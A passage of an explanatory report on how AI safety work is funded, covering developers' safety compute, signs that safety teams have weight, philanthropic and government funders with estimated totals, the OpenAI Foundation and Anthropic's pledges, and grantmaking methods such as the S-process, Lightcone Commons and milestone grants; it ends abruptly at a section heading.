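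If Anthropic used half its compute for research, which is a guess, its 6% of research compute would be 3% of its total compute, compared with the proposed 25%. But AI Futures proposed the 25% rule to deliberately slow AI development, so it is a poor guide to what a developer would choose for itself while still competing.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge is not comparable with Anthropic's figure, because OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date, while Anthropic reported the share of its research compute that it used for safety in one week. Anthropic has asked other developers to publish similar measurements regularly, but acknowledged that the industry has no standard method. According to Soni, OpenAI said the day before Anthropic's post that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released the first six. These reports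 help outsiders to judge the models, but they don't show how much OpenAI spends on making them safer.

### Signs that a safety team has weight

Outsiders rarely see a developer's reporting lines or budgets, so they have to judge from what becomes public. Names and titles are the weakest evidence, as the case of the Mission Alignment team showed. A "head of safety" may have the power to stop a launch, or may just write the report after it.

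How long leaders stay is a better sign and is easy to check. At least three people have led Preparedness since 2023. One departure means little, because people change jobs for many reasons. When several heads of the same team leave or move within three years, either the job has too little power to keep good people or executives don't want anyone in it for long.

A compute figure is more informative when the developer publishes it repeatedly using the same definition. A single week's figure could come from a quiet week, and a company can choose which week to publish. Twelve monthly figures would show whether safety work loses chips each time a big training run starts. The figures would be more useful if someone outside the company could check them, and Anthropic plans to give that job to the outside evaluators it has promised to admit.

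The time between the end of training and the launch also limits what testers can do. If they have five days with a new model, they can repeat last year's tests but will have trouble inventing new ones. Developers sometimes report how long testing took in the documents they publish with new models, and outside evaluators sometimes complain about how little time they had.

Good safety teams also publish results that embarrass their employer. If a team's papers only ever report that the company's methods work, the team is either very lucky or choosing which results to release. How a company treats staff who raise problems also matters, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, for reasons they dispute, has made this harder to judge from published work alone.

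The best evidence that a safety team has influence is a launch or training run that it stopped even though this hurt the company. Anthropic lost sales when it held back Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI lost time when it paused training. Neither case is conclusive, because outsiders don't know whether the safety staff made the decision or the chief executive would have made it anyway. A long record without delays is ambiguous too, since a team that works closely with the model builders may fix most problems before a launch date is set. In that case the company should be able to name some of the problems and what it changed.

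## Where the outside money comes from

Safety researchers who don't work for a developer or a government rely mostly on grants, and a few very rich people supply most of that money. Philanthropic funders gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026, covering policy work and training programmes as well as research. By comparison, Anthropic alone probably used $250 million to $500 million of compute for safety in the first half of 2026.

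### The funders and their sums

No official register of these grants exists. Funders' announcements and outside estimates from the summer of 2026 give the following sums, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Where the latest figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Outside estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Its total for the first half of the year, doubled |
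| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess based on its early grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of the fund's own range |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Outside guess |
| Five smaller funds | 19 | 43 | Mostly the current rate of giving |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 | |
| Governments, outside the total | about 340 over several years | not known | Announced budgets and programmes |

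Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems. The smaller funds are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund, BlueDot Impact and Lightcone Commons. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety careers, began making grants in 2026. Lightcone Commons started the same year with money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others.

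Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, although its giving more than doubles. Giving by other funders grows about fivefold, from $154 million to $793 million, and most of that growth comes from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation.

The funders also make grants of very different sizes. Coefficient's 226 published grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 89 averaged about $390,000, and Manifund's 234 averaged about $26,000. A research group with ten staff can realistically ask only one or two funders for its whole budget, while a student who needs three months' rent can apply to several.

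### How far to trust the table

The $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is the sum of the published grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. The true total may be higher, because Coefficient doesn't publish every grant, or lower, because some of the second fund's grants may concern risks other than AI.

The $1 billion for 2026 is the largest number in the table and one of the least certain. Coefficient gave away about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, so spending that much on AI safety alone would require the whole organisation to grow very fast. There are signs of such growth. An Associated Press story carried by WFTV, a Florida television station, in November 2026 reported that Coefficient had raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that summer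 that it might "grow a lot". But if its AI safety grants reach only $600 million, its share of the total drops to 43%.

Longview reported on its website that it had moved $89 million as of the end of 2025 and $266 million as of June 2026. Doubling that $177 million increase gives about $350 million for the year. That estimate would be too high if the increase included one or two very large gifts in the spring.

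The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate for a whole programme with four subjects, one of which is the safety of AI models. If model safety gets a quarter of the money, the total for 2026 falls by almost $190 million and Coefficient's share rises to 62%. Its share is therefore between two fifths and two thirds, and the best single guess is a little over half.

Some dollars also appear twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Tallinn pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and also backs Lightcone Commons. These overlaps amount to tens of millions of dollars at most. Longview could cause more double counting, because it mainly advises other donors, and a donor and an adviser can both report the same gift.

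### Why totals differ between sources

Suppose a foundation announces a $3 million grant in December 2025 to run a fellowship for AI policy staff over three years. A funding tally could correctly record $3 million for 2025 if it counts announcements, about $1 million a year from 2026 if it counts payments, or nothing if it counts only technical research.

Counting individual grants usually gives the lowest estimate of AI safety funding. The grants that can be found and dated, from the field's beginnings to mid-2026, add up to about $764 million, including about $335 million since the start of 2024. Yet Coefficient's published grants for 2025 alone come to $400 million, more than the itemised total for all funders over those two and a half years. Grants appear in databases late, and some never appear. Even for a single funder, Open Philanthropy, traceable grants come to about $177 million,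 while its own annual totals up to 2024 add up to about $305 million.

Lifetime figures can be just as confusing. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in early 2026, implies that Coefficient had given away about $4 billion across all its causes. In November, the Associated Press put the total since 2014 at more than $8 billion. Coefficient is unlikely to have doubled its lifetime giving in under a year. The larger figure probably includes money it "directed", which can mean advising other people on their gifts.

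The choice of categories can also lead donors to think a problem is far more neglected than it is. Itemised grants for interpretability total only about $1 million over the whole period. A few awards from Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot, at up to $1 million each, would exceed that. Funders often file interpretability work under a broader heading or pay for it through general support, and developers employ many of the people who do it.

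Private investment is harder still to classify. Investors have put about $268 million into start-ups that sell safety or security products, including $108.5 million for Protect AI, which secures AI systems against attack, and $50 million for Goodfire, which works on interpretability. These companies do some research that a grant might otherwise have paid for, but their investors expect a return and can redirect them towards whatever sells. It is sensible to note this money but leave it out of the total.

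### From one donor to several

For most of the field's history, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple, were the dominant source of outside money. Open Philanthropy, which spent their fortune, put about $1.2 million into technical safety research in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The total jumped to $43 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a general support grant to OpenAI, so the increase did not reflect a boom in research. Annual funding peaked at about $82 million in 2021.

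In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up a second large source of funding, the FTX Future Fund. Within months it had promised about $160 million across all its causes. Its traceable AI safety grants came to $18.7 million, and a rough estimate of its total giving to AI safety is $32 million. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, received $6.6 million from the fund in July 2022.

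FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Organisations that had hired people based on the fund's promises lost the money. Some that had already been paid had to return it, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can reclaim certain payments it made before it failed. As a result, some grantees still ask where a donor's wealth comes from and are less reassured by a signed grant agreement than they used to be.

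Redwood survived because Open Philanthropy also funded it, with $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. OpenAI later brought Redwood in to help investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, more than Open Philanthropy gave it in 2021, 2022 and 2023 combined.

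Governments began to spend serious money in 2023. The main sums announced since then, with a few older programmes, are:

- about $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, including its share of the Alignment Project
- $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency
- $36.5 million for Canada's institute
- $20 million from the US National Science Foundation
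- $19.7 million for Australia's institute
- about $10 million each from the American standards agency NIST, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the European Union's AI Office

In counts of individual grants, governments overtake philanthropy at around this point, but only if an institute's entire budget is treated as a grant. Much of the British money pays for the institute's own staff and tests, and outside researchers can't apply for it. The listed sums, spread over several years, add up to less than Coefficient's published grants for 2025 alone. Governments have made the field less dependent on one couple, but not by as much as the itemised figures suggest.

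Developers have given outsiders very little by comparison. The companies' main joint vehicle, the AI Safety Fund, had raised a little over $10 million in all, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The fund awarded about $4 million in 2024 and $5.2 million in 2025.

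### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and appoints its board. When OpenAI finished reorganising its business as a for-profit company in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares and rights to more. According to a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights at the end of 2025, which made it the largest American charity by assets. It had started that year with about $14 million.

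Many articles still value the foundation's stake in OpenAI at $130 billion, a figure from October 2025 that implies a price of $500 billion for the whole company. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November. A 26% stake would now be worth $325 billion, but the foundation's is probably somewhat smaller because OpenAI issued new shares to those investors. If the new shares diluted the foundation in proportion, it holds about 22%, worth about $275 billion.

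Almost none of this is cash, and the foundation has a short record of giving. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. The Observer found two safety grants among these, $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to community groups for purposes such as AI literacy and civic life, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. That left about $500,000 for everything else, so the table's zero for 2025 is close to correct.

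The foundation has promised much more than this. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with AI's risks, but set no date for spending it. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* of a target of at least $1 billion over the following year, across four programmes covering life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and communities. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the tax filing, the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December and paid out several hundred million, so it has met the one-year target, at least in approvals. At that rate of approval, about $1.5 billion a year, the $25 billion would last until about 2043.

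Safety research gets a modest part of this. Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote that the programme he runs was finalising more than $130 million in grants in four areas:

- biosecurity, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air
- cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford good defences
- AI's effects on young people
- model safety, which includes independent evaluators, ways to verify that companies use models safely, and alignment research

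Of the four areas, only the last, model safety, is plainly safety research in the sense used by developers and most other funders. Parts of the first two also reduce harm from misuse, but some of those measures, such as air filters, work equally well against a natural epidemic. If the four areas received equal amounts, model safety would get about $33 million. Other announced grants include $100 million for life sciences, more than $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). With that equal split, model safety would account for roughly 8% of the total for all these grants.

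That percentage could rise. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiment on learning from human preferences, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. But at the start of October the foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's essay as the latest news of the resilience programme, so outsiders could not yet check the split. Quoting the $167 billion as money for AI safety overstates the amount by several orders of magnitude.

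### Anthropic's fund, founders and staff

Anthropic's owners have made three promises. The company itself announced a Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, and committed 5% of its stock to it. That stake was worth $75 billion at the offer price, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Sultan and Shah noted in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that stockholders still had to approve the plan. If the board agrees, the fund may grow by a further 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed. Anthropic has also yet to announce who will govern the fund, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*.

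Anthropic's new public benefit fund, to which it has committed 5% of its stock, may give nothing to safety researchers. Anthropic's examples of uses for the money, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help with AI's effects on work. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, much of its safety and interpretability research would continue inside the company. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means we can infer very little from the fund's size about the outlook for an independent safety group.

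The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, so it won't have to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, as American law requires of private foundations. The OpenAI Foundation is also exempt because it isn't a private foundation. Under the rule, it would have had to pay out about $8 billion a year on its 2025 assets, more than five times its present rate of approvals.

The second promise comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the same pledge at about $38 billion. The pledge nearly tripled in value in nine months because Anthropic's valuation rose, and it could lose value as easily. The money can also go to any cause, not only AI safety. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that at least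 one co-founder will soon give to a government savings scheme for children.

The third set of promises comes from employees, and it may matter most for safety research. Anthropic matches the shares its staff donate, and it matched early hires' donations three to one. About half the staff take part. Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and the matching programme together commit about 20% of its shares to public purposes. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders for about 7.5%, which would leave 7% or 8% for employees and the match, roughly as much as the founders pledged.

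Much of this goes into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. If an engineer puts in $1 million of shares, Anthropic might add $3 million, and the engineer takes the tax deduction straight away. The charity then owns the money, and the engineer recommends grants from it. The law sets no deadline, so she may recommend a grant to a safety group next month or no grants for ten years. Money can therefore count as given to charity long before any researcher receives it. Many employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

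### How much might reach safety research

Berger told the news site Semafor that wealth from AI companies could add about $40 billion a year to American giving, a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has now done so, and OpenAI expects to follow in 2027. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated the increase at $37 billion a year or more.

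If just 4.5% of $40 billion went to AI safety, it would match everything philanthropic funders expect to give the field in 2026. That seems possible, since many Anthropic employees chose the company because they worry about AI. But it is far from certain, because global health and animal welfare charities are courting the same people. The founders also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that compares causes by the good done per dollar, and those ties could lead them to give to any of these causes. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, expects a good deal of the money to pass through advisers such as Coefficient and Longview. If it does, the advisers will influence far more research than they fund themselves, even as Coefficient's share of total funding falls.

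The advisers will also need staff to spend the money well. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, roughly one for every $14 million it may give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme seemed to have two people in the summer, though it has been hiring. Grantmakers with that much money per employee tend to write large cheques to organisations they already know, because one $20 million grant takes less work than forty grants of $500,000.

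Some donors have concluded that they should give sooner. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that a dollar given before the new money arrives does more good than one given afterwards. This applies the usual neglectedness argument to years instead of problems. He also pointed out that a crash in Anthropic's share price would shrink future gifts, but that, unlike with FTX money, nobody could demand the return of donations already made, because the shares were legitimately earned.

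Grantees face the opposite risk from Kaufman's donors, because they may commit money before they receive it. If a small research group hires five people in January because it expects gifts in the summer, it must pay them in the meantime. The gifts depend on a share price, a tax decision and whether an engineer still wants to give. Until the money arrives, it is safer for the group to budget from signed grants and keep a list of people to hire next.

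## Choosing which research to fund

A donor funding safety research can wait for applications, send staff out to find people, or delegate the decision to someone whose judgement she trusts. The method affects which research happens. An engineer who knows nobody in the field may hear about funding only through a public call, while a famous mathematician may consider a grant only if the funder contacts him directly.

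### Open calls

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research, which was open to anyone, went through four steps:

1. The applicant sent a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to answer within two weeks.
2. Staff invited promising applicants to send a research plan, a timeline, a budget and a description of their organisation. They told some others to revise and resubmit.
3. For a small grant, staff held a short video call. For a larger one, they went back to the applicant with their main doubts.
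4. Staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and paid after legal checks.

Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for the use of commercial models, a single project, a new professor's laboratory or a new organisation, though staff set a higher bar for new organisations.

The short first step saves applicants a great deal of work. Suppose a full proposal takes 40 hours to write and a short one takes three. If all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project, the British-led programme described earlier, had written full proposals, they would have spent 32,000 hours. With a short first stage and 101 full proposals, the total would be about 6,400. But an unknown applicant has little room to explain an unusual idea in 300 words, so reviewers probably rely on applicants' names and past work.

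Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does not seem to have published how many people applied in 2025, how many got grants or how much it spent. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS, but that total includes grants the team found by other routes. The AI Security Institute did publish results for the Alignment Project, including how many applicants succeeded. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The programme had raised £27 million by then, or £450,000 each if it all went to the first 60 projects. Figures like these can help applicants decide whether to spend a week on a proposal.

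### Staff who go looking

For years Open Philanthropy barely used open calls. In *Can I apply for a grant?*, it said it expected to find most grants through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals, an approach funders call active grantmaking.

A grantmaker starts with a gap, such as a lack of people who can check whether a company's model weights are secure. Once she has made the case for filling it, she looks for somebody to do the work. Hazell (2026), who made AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, describes two ways of doing this in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. The grantmaker can write a plan for an organisation that doesn't exist yet and pitch it to several possible founders, or she can persuade an existing grantee to start a new line of work. Once someone agrees, she helps with the plan and budget, investigates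 the proposal as she would any other, and recommends it to a more senior colleague.

Coefficient Giving's favourite example is MATS, which began as a side project by some Stanford students who wanted to prepare software engineers for safety careers. Coefficient Giving gave the project $250,000 in 2019. Its first group had five fellows, and it had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that a small early grant can matter a lot, but funders choose which stories to tell, and nobody publishes a list of failed organisations that grantmakers had proposed. Hazell also admits that he can't describe many of the best examples because they are sensitive.

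Active grantmaking also weakens a check that open calls provide, because the person who thought of the project, recruited its founder and improved its budget is also expected to judge it impartially. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. If the investigator is already attached to the idea, much of the independent scrutiny falls to the other approver.

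### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, uses a more mechanical method. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, and the S stands for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round in which twelve recommenders advised Tallinn. Six of them worked on a main track, three on a track about fairness and three on a track about freedom. The round ran roughly like this:

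1. People with small budgets of their own, called speculation grantors, could pay an applicant early. An applicant who got such a grant was sure of a place in the round.
2. Each recommender drew a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant already had a given amount.
3. The recommenders discussed the applicants and revised their curves.
4. Tallinn drew curves for the recommenders, showing how much he valued letting each one direct another dollar.
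5. A program turned all the curves into a sum for each applicant.
6. Tallinn made final adjustments. He remained free to ignore the result.

Mowshowitz (2026), who has been a recommender four times, describes the program's fifth step in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. The recommenders in effect take turns, each giving to the applicant whose next dollar they value most.

In a hypothetical funding round, a funder has $1 million and two recommenders, Ines and Tom, whom it trusts equally. A testing group, a theory group and a training course have applied. The table shows how much Ines and Tom each value the next $100,000 for each applicant, depending on how much money it already has.

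| Recommender and applicant | Has nothing | Has $100,000 | Has $200,000 | Has $300,000 | Has $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, testing group | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ines, theory group | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ines, training course | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom, testing group | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Tom, theory group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom, training course | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The numbers fall from left to right because a group's first $100,000 might pay for its best researcher and its fifth for a nicer office. Ines and Tom now take turns giving away $100,000 at a time. A real program would use much smaller amounts.

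| Turn | Who gives | Best option | Next best | Recipient's new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines | Testing, 10 | Theory, 7 | $100,000 |
| 2 | Tom | Course, 8 | Testing, 7 | $100,000 |
| 3 | Ines | Testing, 8 | Theory, 7 | $200,000 |
| 4 | Tom | Course, 6 | Testing, 5 | $200,000 |
| 5 | Ines | Theory, 7 | Testing, 6 | $100,000 |
| 6 | Tom | Testing, 5 | Course, 4 | $300,000 |
| 7 | Ines | Theory, 5 | Testing, 4 | $200,000 |
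| 8 | Tom | Course, 4 | Testing, 3 | $300,000 |
| 9 | Ines | Testing, 4 | Theory, 3 | $400,000 |
| 10 | Tom | Course, 2 | Testing, 1 | $400,000 |

The testing group and the training course get $400,000 each, and the theory group gets $200,000. At turn 2, Tom would have funded the testing group if Ines had not just done so. At turn 5, Ines switches from the testing group to the theory group because she now values the theory group's first $100,000 more than the testing group's next $100,000. Only the order of each person's own numbers affects the result, so Ines would gain nothing by multiplying all of hers by ten.

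The theory group gets money even though Tom thinks it is worthless. It would have received nothing if both recommenders had to approve each grant. The fund intends this outcome, and says the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, was recommended for $119,000 even though two recommenders publicly disowned the grant.

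Suppose the funder trusts Ines more and lets her place the first $400,000 alone before she and Tom take turns, so that she directs $700,000 and Tom $300,000. The testing group still gets $400,000, the theory group's grant rises to $300,000 and the course's falls to $300,000. Ines controls $200,000 more than before, but only $100,000 moves between applicants, because she now covers the part of the testing group's grant that Tom used to pay.

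Ines can also cheat. In the original round with equal turns, suppose she pretends to value the theory group's first $300,000 above everything else. Tom sees that the testing group is unfunded and gives it $200,000 instead of $100,000. The testing group still finishes with $400,000, but the theory group has $300,000 and the course gets $100,000 less. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system a little, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. That is believable when a dozen people meet repeatedly and read each other's notes, but cheating would be harder to spot among strangers.

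The 2024 round recommended $19.01 million. Of this, $1.69 million was directed by a simulated recommender that the organisers had added, whose curves were the average of the other recommenders' curves. It helped applicants that many recommenders liked a little. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, got all of its $97,000 through the simulated recommender, while all of MATS's $639,000 came from the main track.

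Early grants sometimes far exceeded the final recommendation. A laboratory at the Australian National University received $480,000 from a speculation grantor, and the round later recommended only $32,000, but the laboratory was entitled to keep the larger sum. This case accounts for over half of the $850,000 by which early grants exceeded recommendations, a fairly small cost for paying dozens of organisations months sooner.

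### Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds centered on Tallinn and a small circle of advisers. In the summer of 2026, Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, opened a version that any large donor can join. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with a new round every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million.

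Each funder ranks projects, evaluators (the platform's word for recommenders) or both. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second funder then covers the remaining $50,000 alone, bringing its total to $75,000 as well. If somebody joins or leaves, the program recalculates every grant.

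At the end of the round, each funder locks in a budget and an order. A funder who doesn't pay within two months can't take part again.

Habryka also dropped several of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, and there are no special tracks. Evaluators don't have to look at every application or attend meetings, which addresses a problem with the older fund. Its 2026 round had over 200 applications and officially expected 30 hours from each recommender, or about nine minutes per application with no time left for meetings. Mowshowitz, who often spent several times the official hours, wrote that the process "was clearly breaking down".

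With this change, an evaluator may never speak to the others, which weakens the mutual scrutiny that discourages gaming. Habryka expects funders to put less trust in evaluators who stay silent and send less money through them, which should help if the funders pay attention. He estimates that a funder who brings her own evaluator could finish in two or three hours, and that one who has to work out whom to trust should set aside ten.

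Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their advice, and the platform takes another 3%. If the seven evaluators confirmed at the launch directed equal shares of $20 million, each would earn about $57,000. That is enough to attract good people, but the commission also rewards evaluators for persuading funders to send more money through them, even when the best advice would be to wait.

### Regranting

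A funder can also let individuals choose grants on their own. Manifund gives a budget to a chosen person, called a regrantor, who finds a project or picks one from the proposals on the site, pledges an amount and explains the choice in public. Manifund's staff pay the grant after checking that it is legal and legitimate. Skipping the committee suits Manifund's small grants, because a week of a committee's time could cost more than a bad grant.

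The main danger is that a regrantor backs friends or people who think as she does. Public explanations help a little. Lightcone Commons tries to add a financial check to a similar scheme called direct grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 immediately and the project then wins funding in the next full round, the $10,000 returns to the grantor's budget. Grantors whose choices don't impress the evaluators eventually run out of money, though funders can top up the budget of someone who took a good risk on a project that narrowly missed funding.

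This refund rewards grantors for predicting what the evaluators will like. A grantor who backs an idea that the evaluators don't yet understand will run out of money, just like one who backs bad ideas.

### Calls for founders

Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind* in 2026 to encourage people to start new organisations. Alongside a public call, it pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders, employs talent scouts and holds pitch days. It especially hopes to attract staff from companies building advanced AI.

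An applicant sends a first submission. Staff invite promising candidates to send a proposal with their track record and plans, and then hold a short pitch meeting, which the strongest candidates can reach directly. They aim to decide quickly afterwards. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Sum | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Test an idea and build a team |
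| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and grow the organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not fixed | Set up a large organisation or expand a proven one |

Founders can apply for the next stage as soon as they are ready, perhaps after three months. Venture capitalists work in a similar way, but they can track a start-up's sales. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that a safety nonprofit has no such measure, and that even a company's revenue wouldn't show whether it was preventing a catastrophe. Founders may therefore advance because they have hired well and talk convincingly, before anyone knows whether their research is good.

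Coefficient Giving also warns in the call that it won't answer everyone. It automatically filters out submissions that its software identifies as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, and an honest applicant who hears nothing can't find out whether it filtered out her submission.

### The terms of a grant

Nearly every grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 list is general support, which makes it easier for a group to change direction when its research fails. Suppose a group wins $600,000 to study debate between AI systems and discovers in the fourth month that its method doesn't work. It can start on something better immediately if the grant is general support. Under a project grant, it has to ask the funder first, and it may be tempted to continue with the failed method because the contract describes it. A funder might still prefer a project grant for a university if it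 wants to pay for one professor's experiment and not for the department.

The length of a grant affects whom the grantee can hire. Few people will leave a secure job for a post with nine months of funding. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered project grants of six months to two years. Its larger recent grants are generally longer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

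Funders can use milestones to promise a large sum without handing it all over at once. Hazell says grantmakers sometimes make the second half of a grant depend on reaching one. The most prominent case is Resolution, a nonprofit that began in June 2026 to work on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. It is led by Geoffrey Irving, known as the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant, the largest that Coefficient Giving had made for AI safety. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put the grant at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI in its nonprofit days.

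According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for regranting to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring success and computing needs. Resolution did not announce the hiring target or the period the grant covers.

These conditions depend on Resolution's hiring and compute rather than its research results. That is sensible because Resolution says evidence that alignment is hard would also be useful, and a payment that depended on a breakthrough would penalise it for reporting such evidence. Hiring and compute are also easy to check. But the hiring condition gives a new organisation a reason to hire quickly, and nothing in the announced terms would stop the funding if good researchers with plenty of compute produced nothing for two years. Coefficient Giving would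 have to use its judgement at renewal.

### Too few grantmakers

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. His count rose to between 70 and 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs, and Coefficient Giving has been hiring since. If philanthropic funders give $1.8 billion this year, that is $30 million to $60 million for each person in the narrower count.

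Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund wait too long or be rejected because nobody had time to examine them. He has a professional interest in grantmaking and went on to work for another funder, but Coefficient Giving also says that limited staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work, but said that when the team looked for what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" to find few excellent proposals ready for funding. Hazell worked on policy and Favaloro on technical research, so both may be right about their own fields. A funder with a backlog of good proposals needs more reviewers, while one that receives few needs people who can persuade talented researchers to write them, which is slower and harder. Jake Mendel,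 a technical grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says he already spends most of his time on getting better proposals.

Coefficient Giving has responded mainly by making larger grants and deciding on them in fewer steps. It made most of its grants above $20 million for AI safety and biosecurity in 2026, and it committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. This lets each grantmaker move more money but adds no scrutiny per dollar. The approach is reasonable if powerful AI is only a few years away, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may be, but would look careless if it is further off. The funder says it still puts impact ahead of spending and expects to keep turning down many good proposals.

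A funder under strain may close a call because staff have moved on, as Open Philanthropy's staff mostly had by the last months of its 2025 call. It may also renew large grants to familiar organisations while small new grants wait, or stop promising to reply to applicants.

### Personal networks and slow replies

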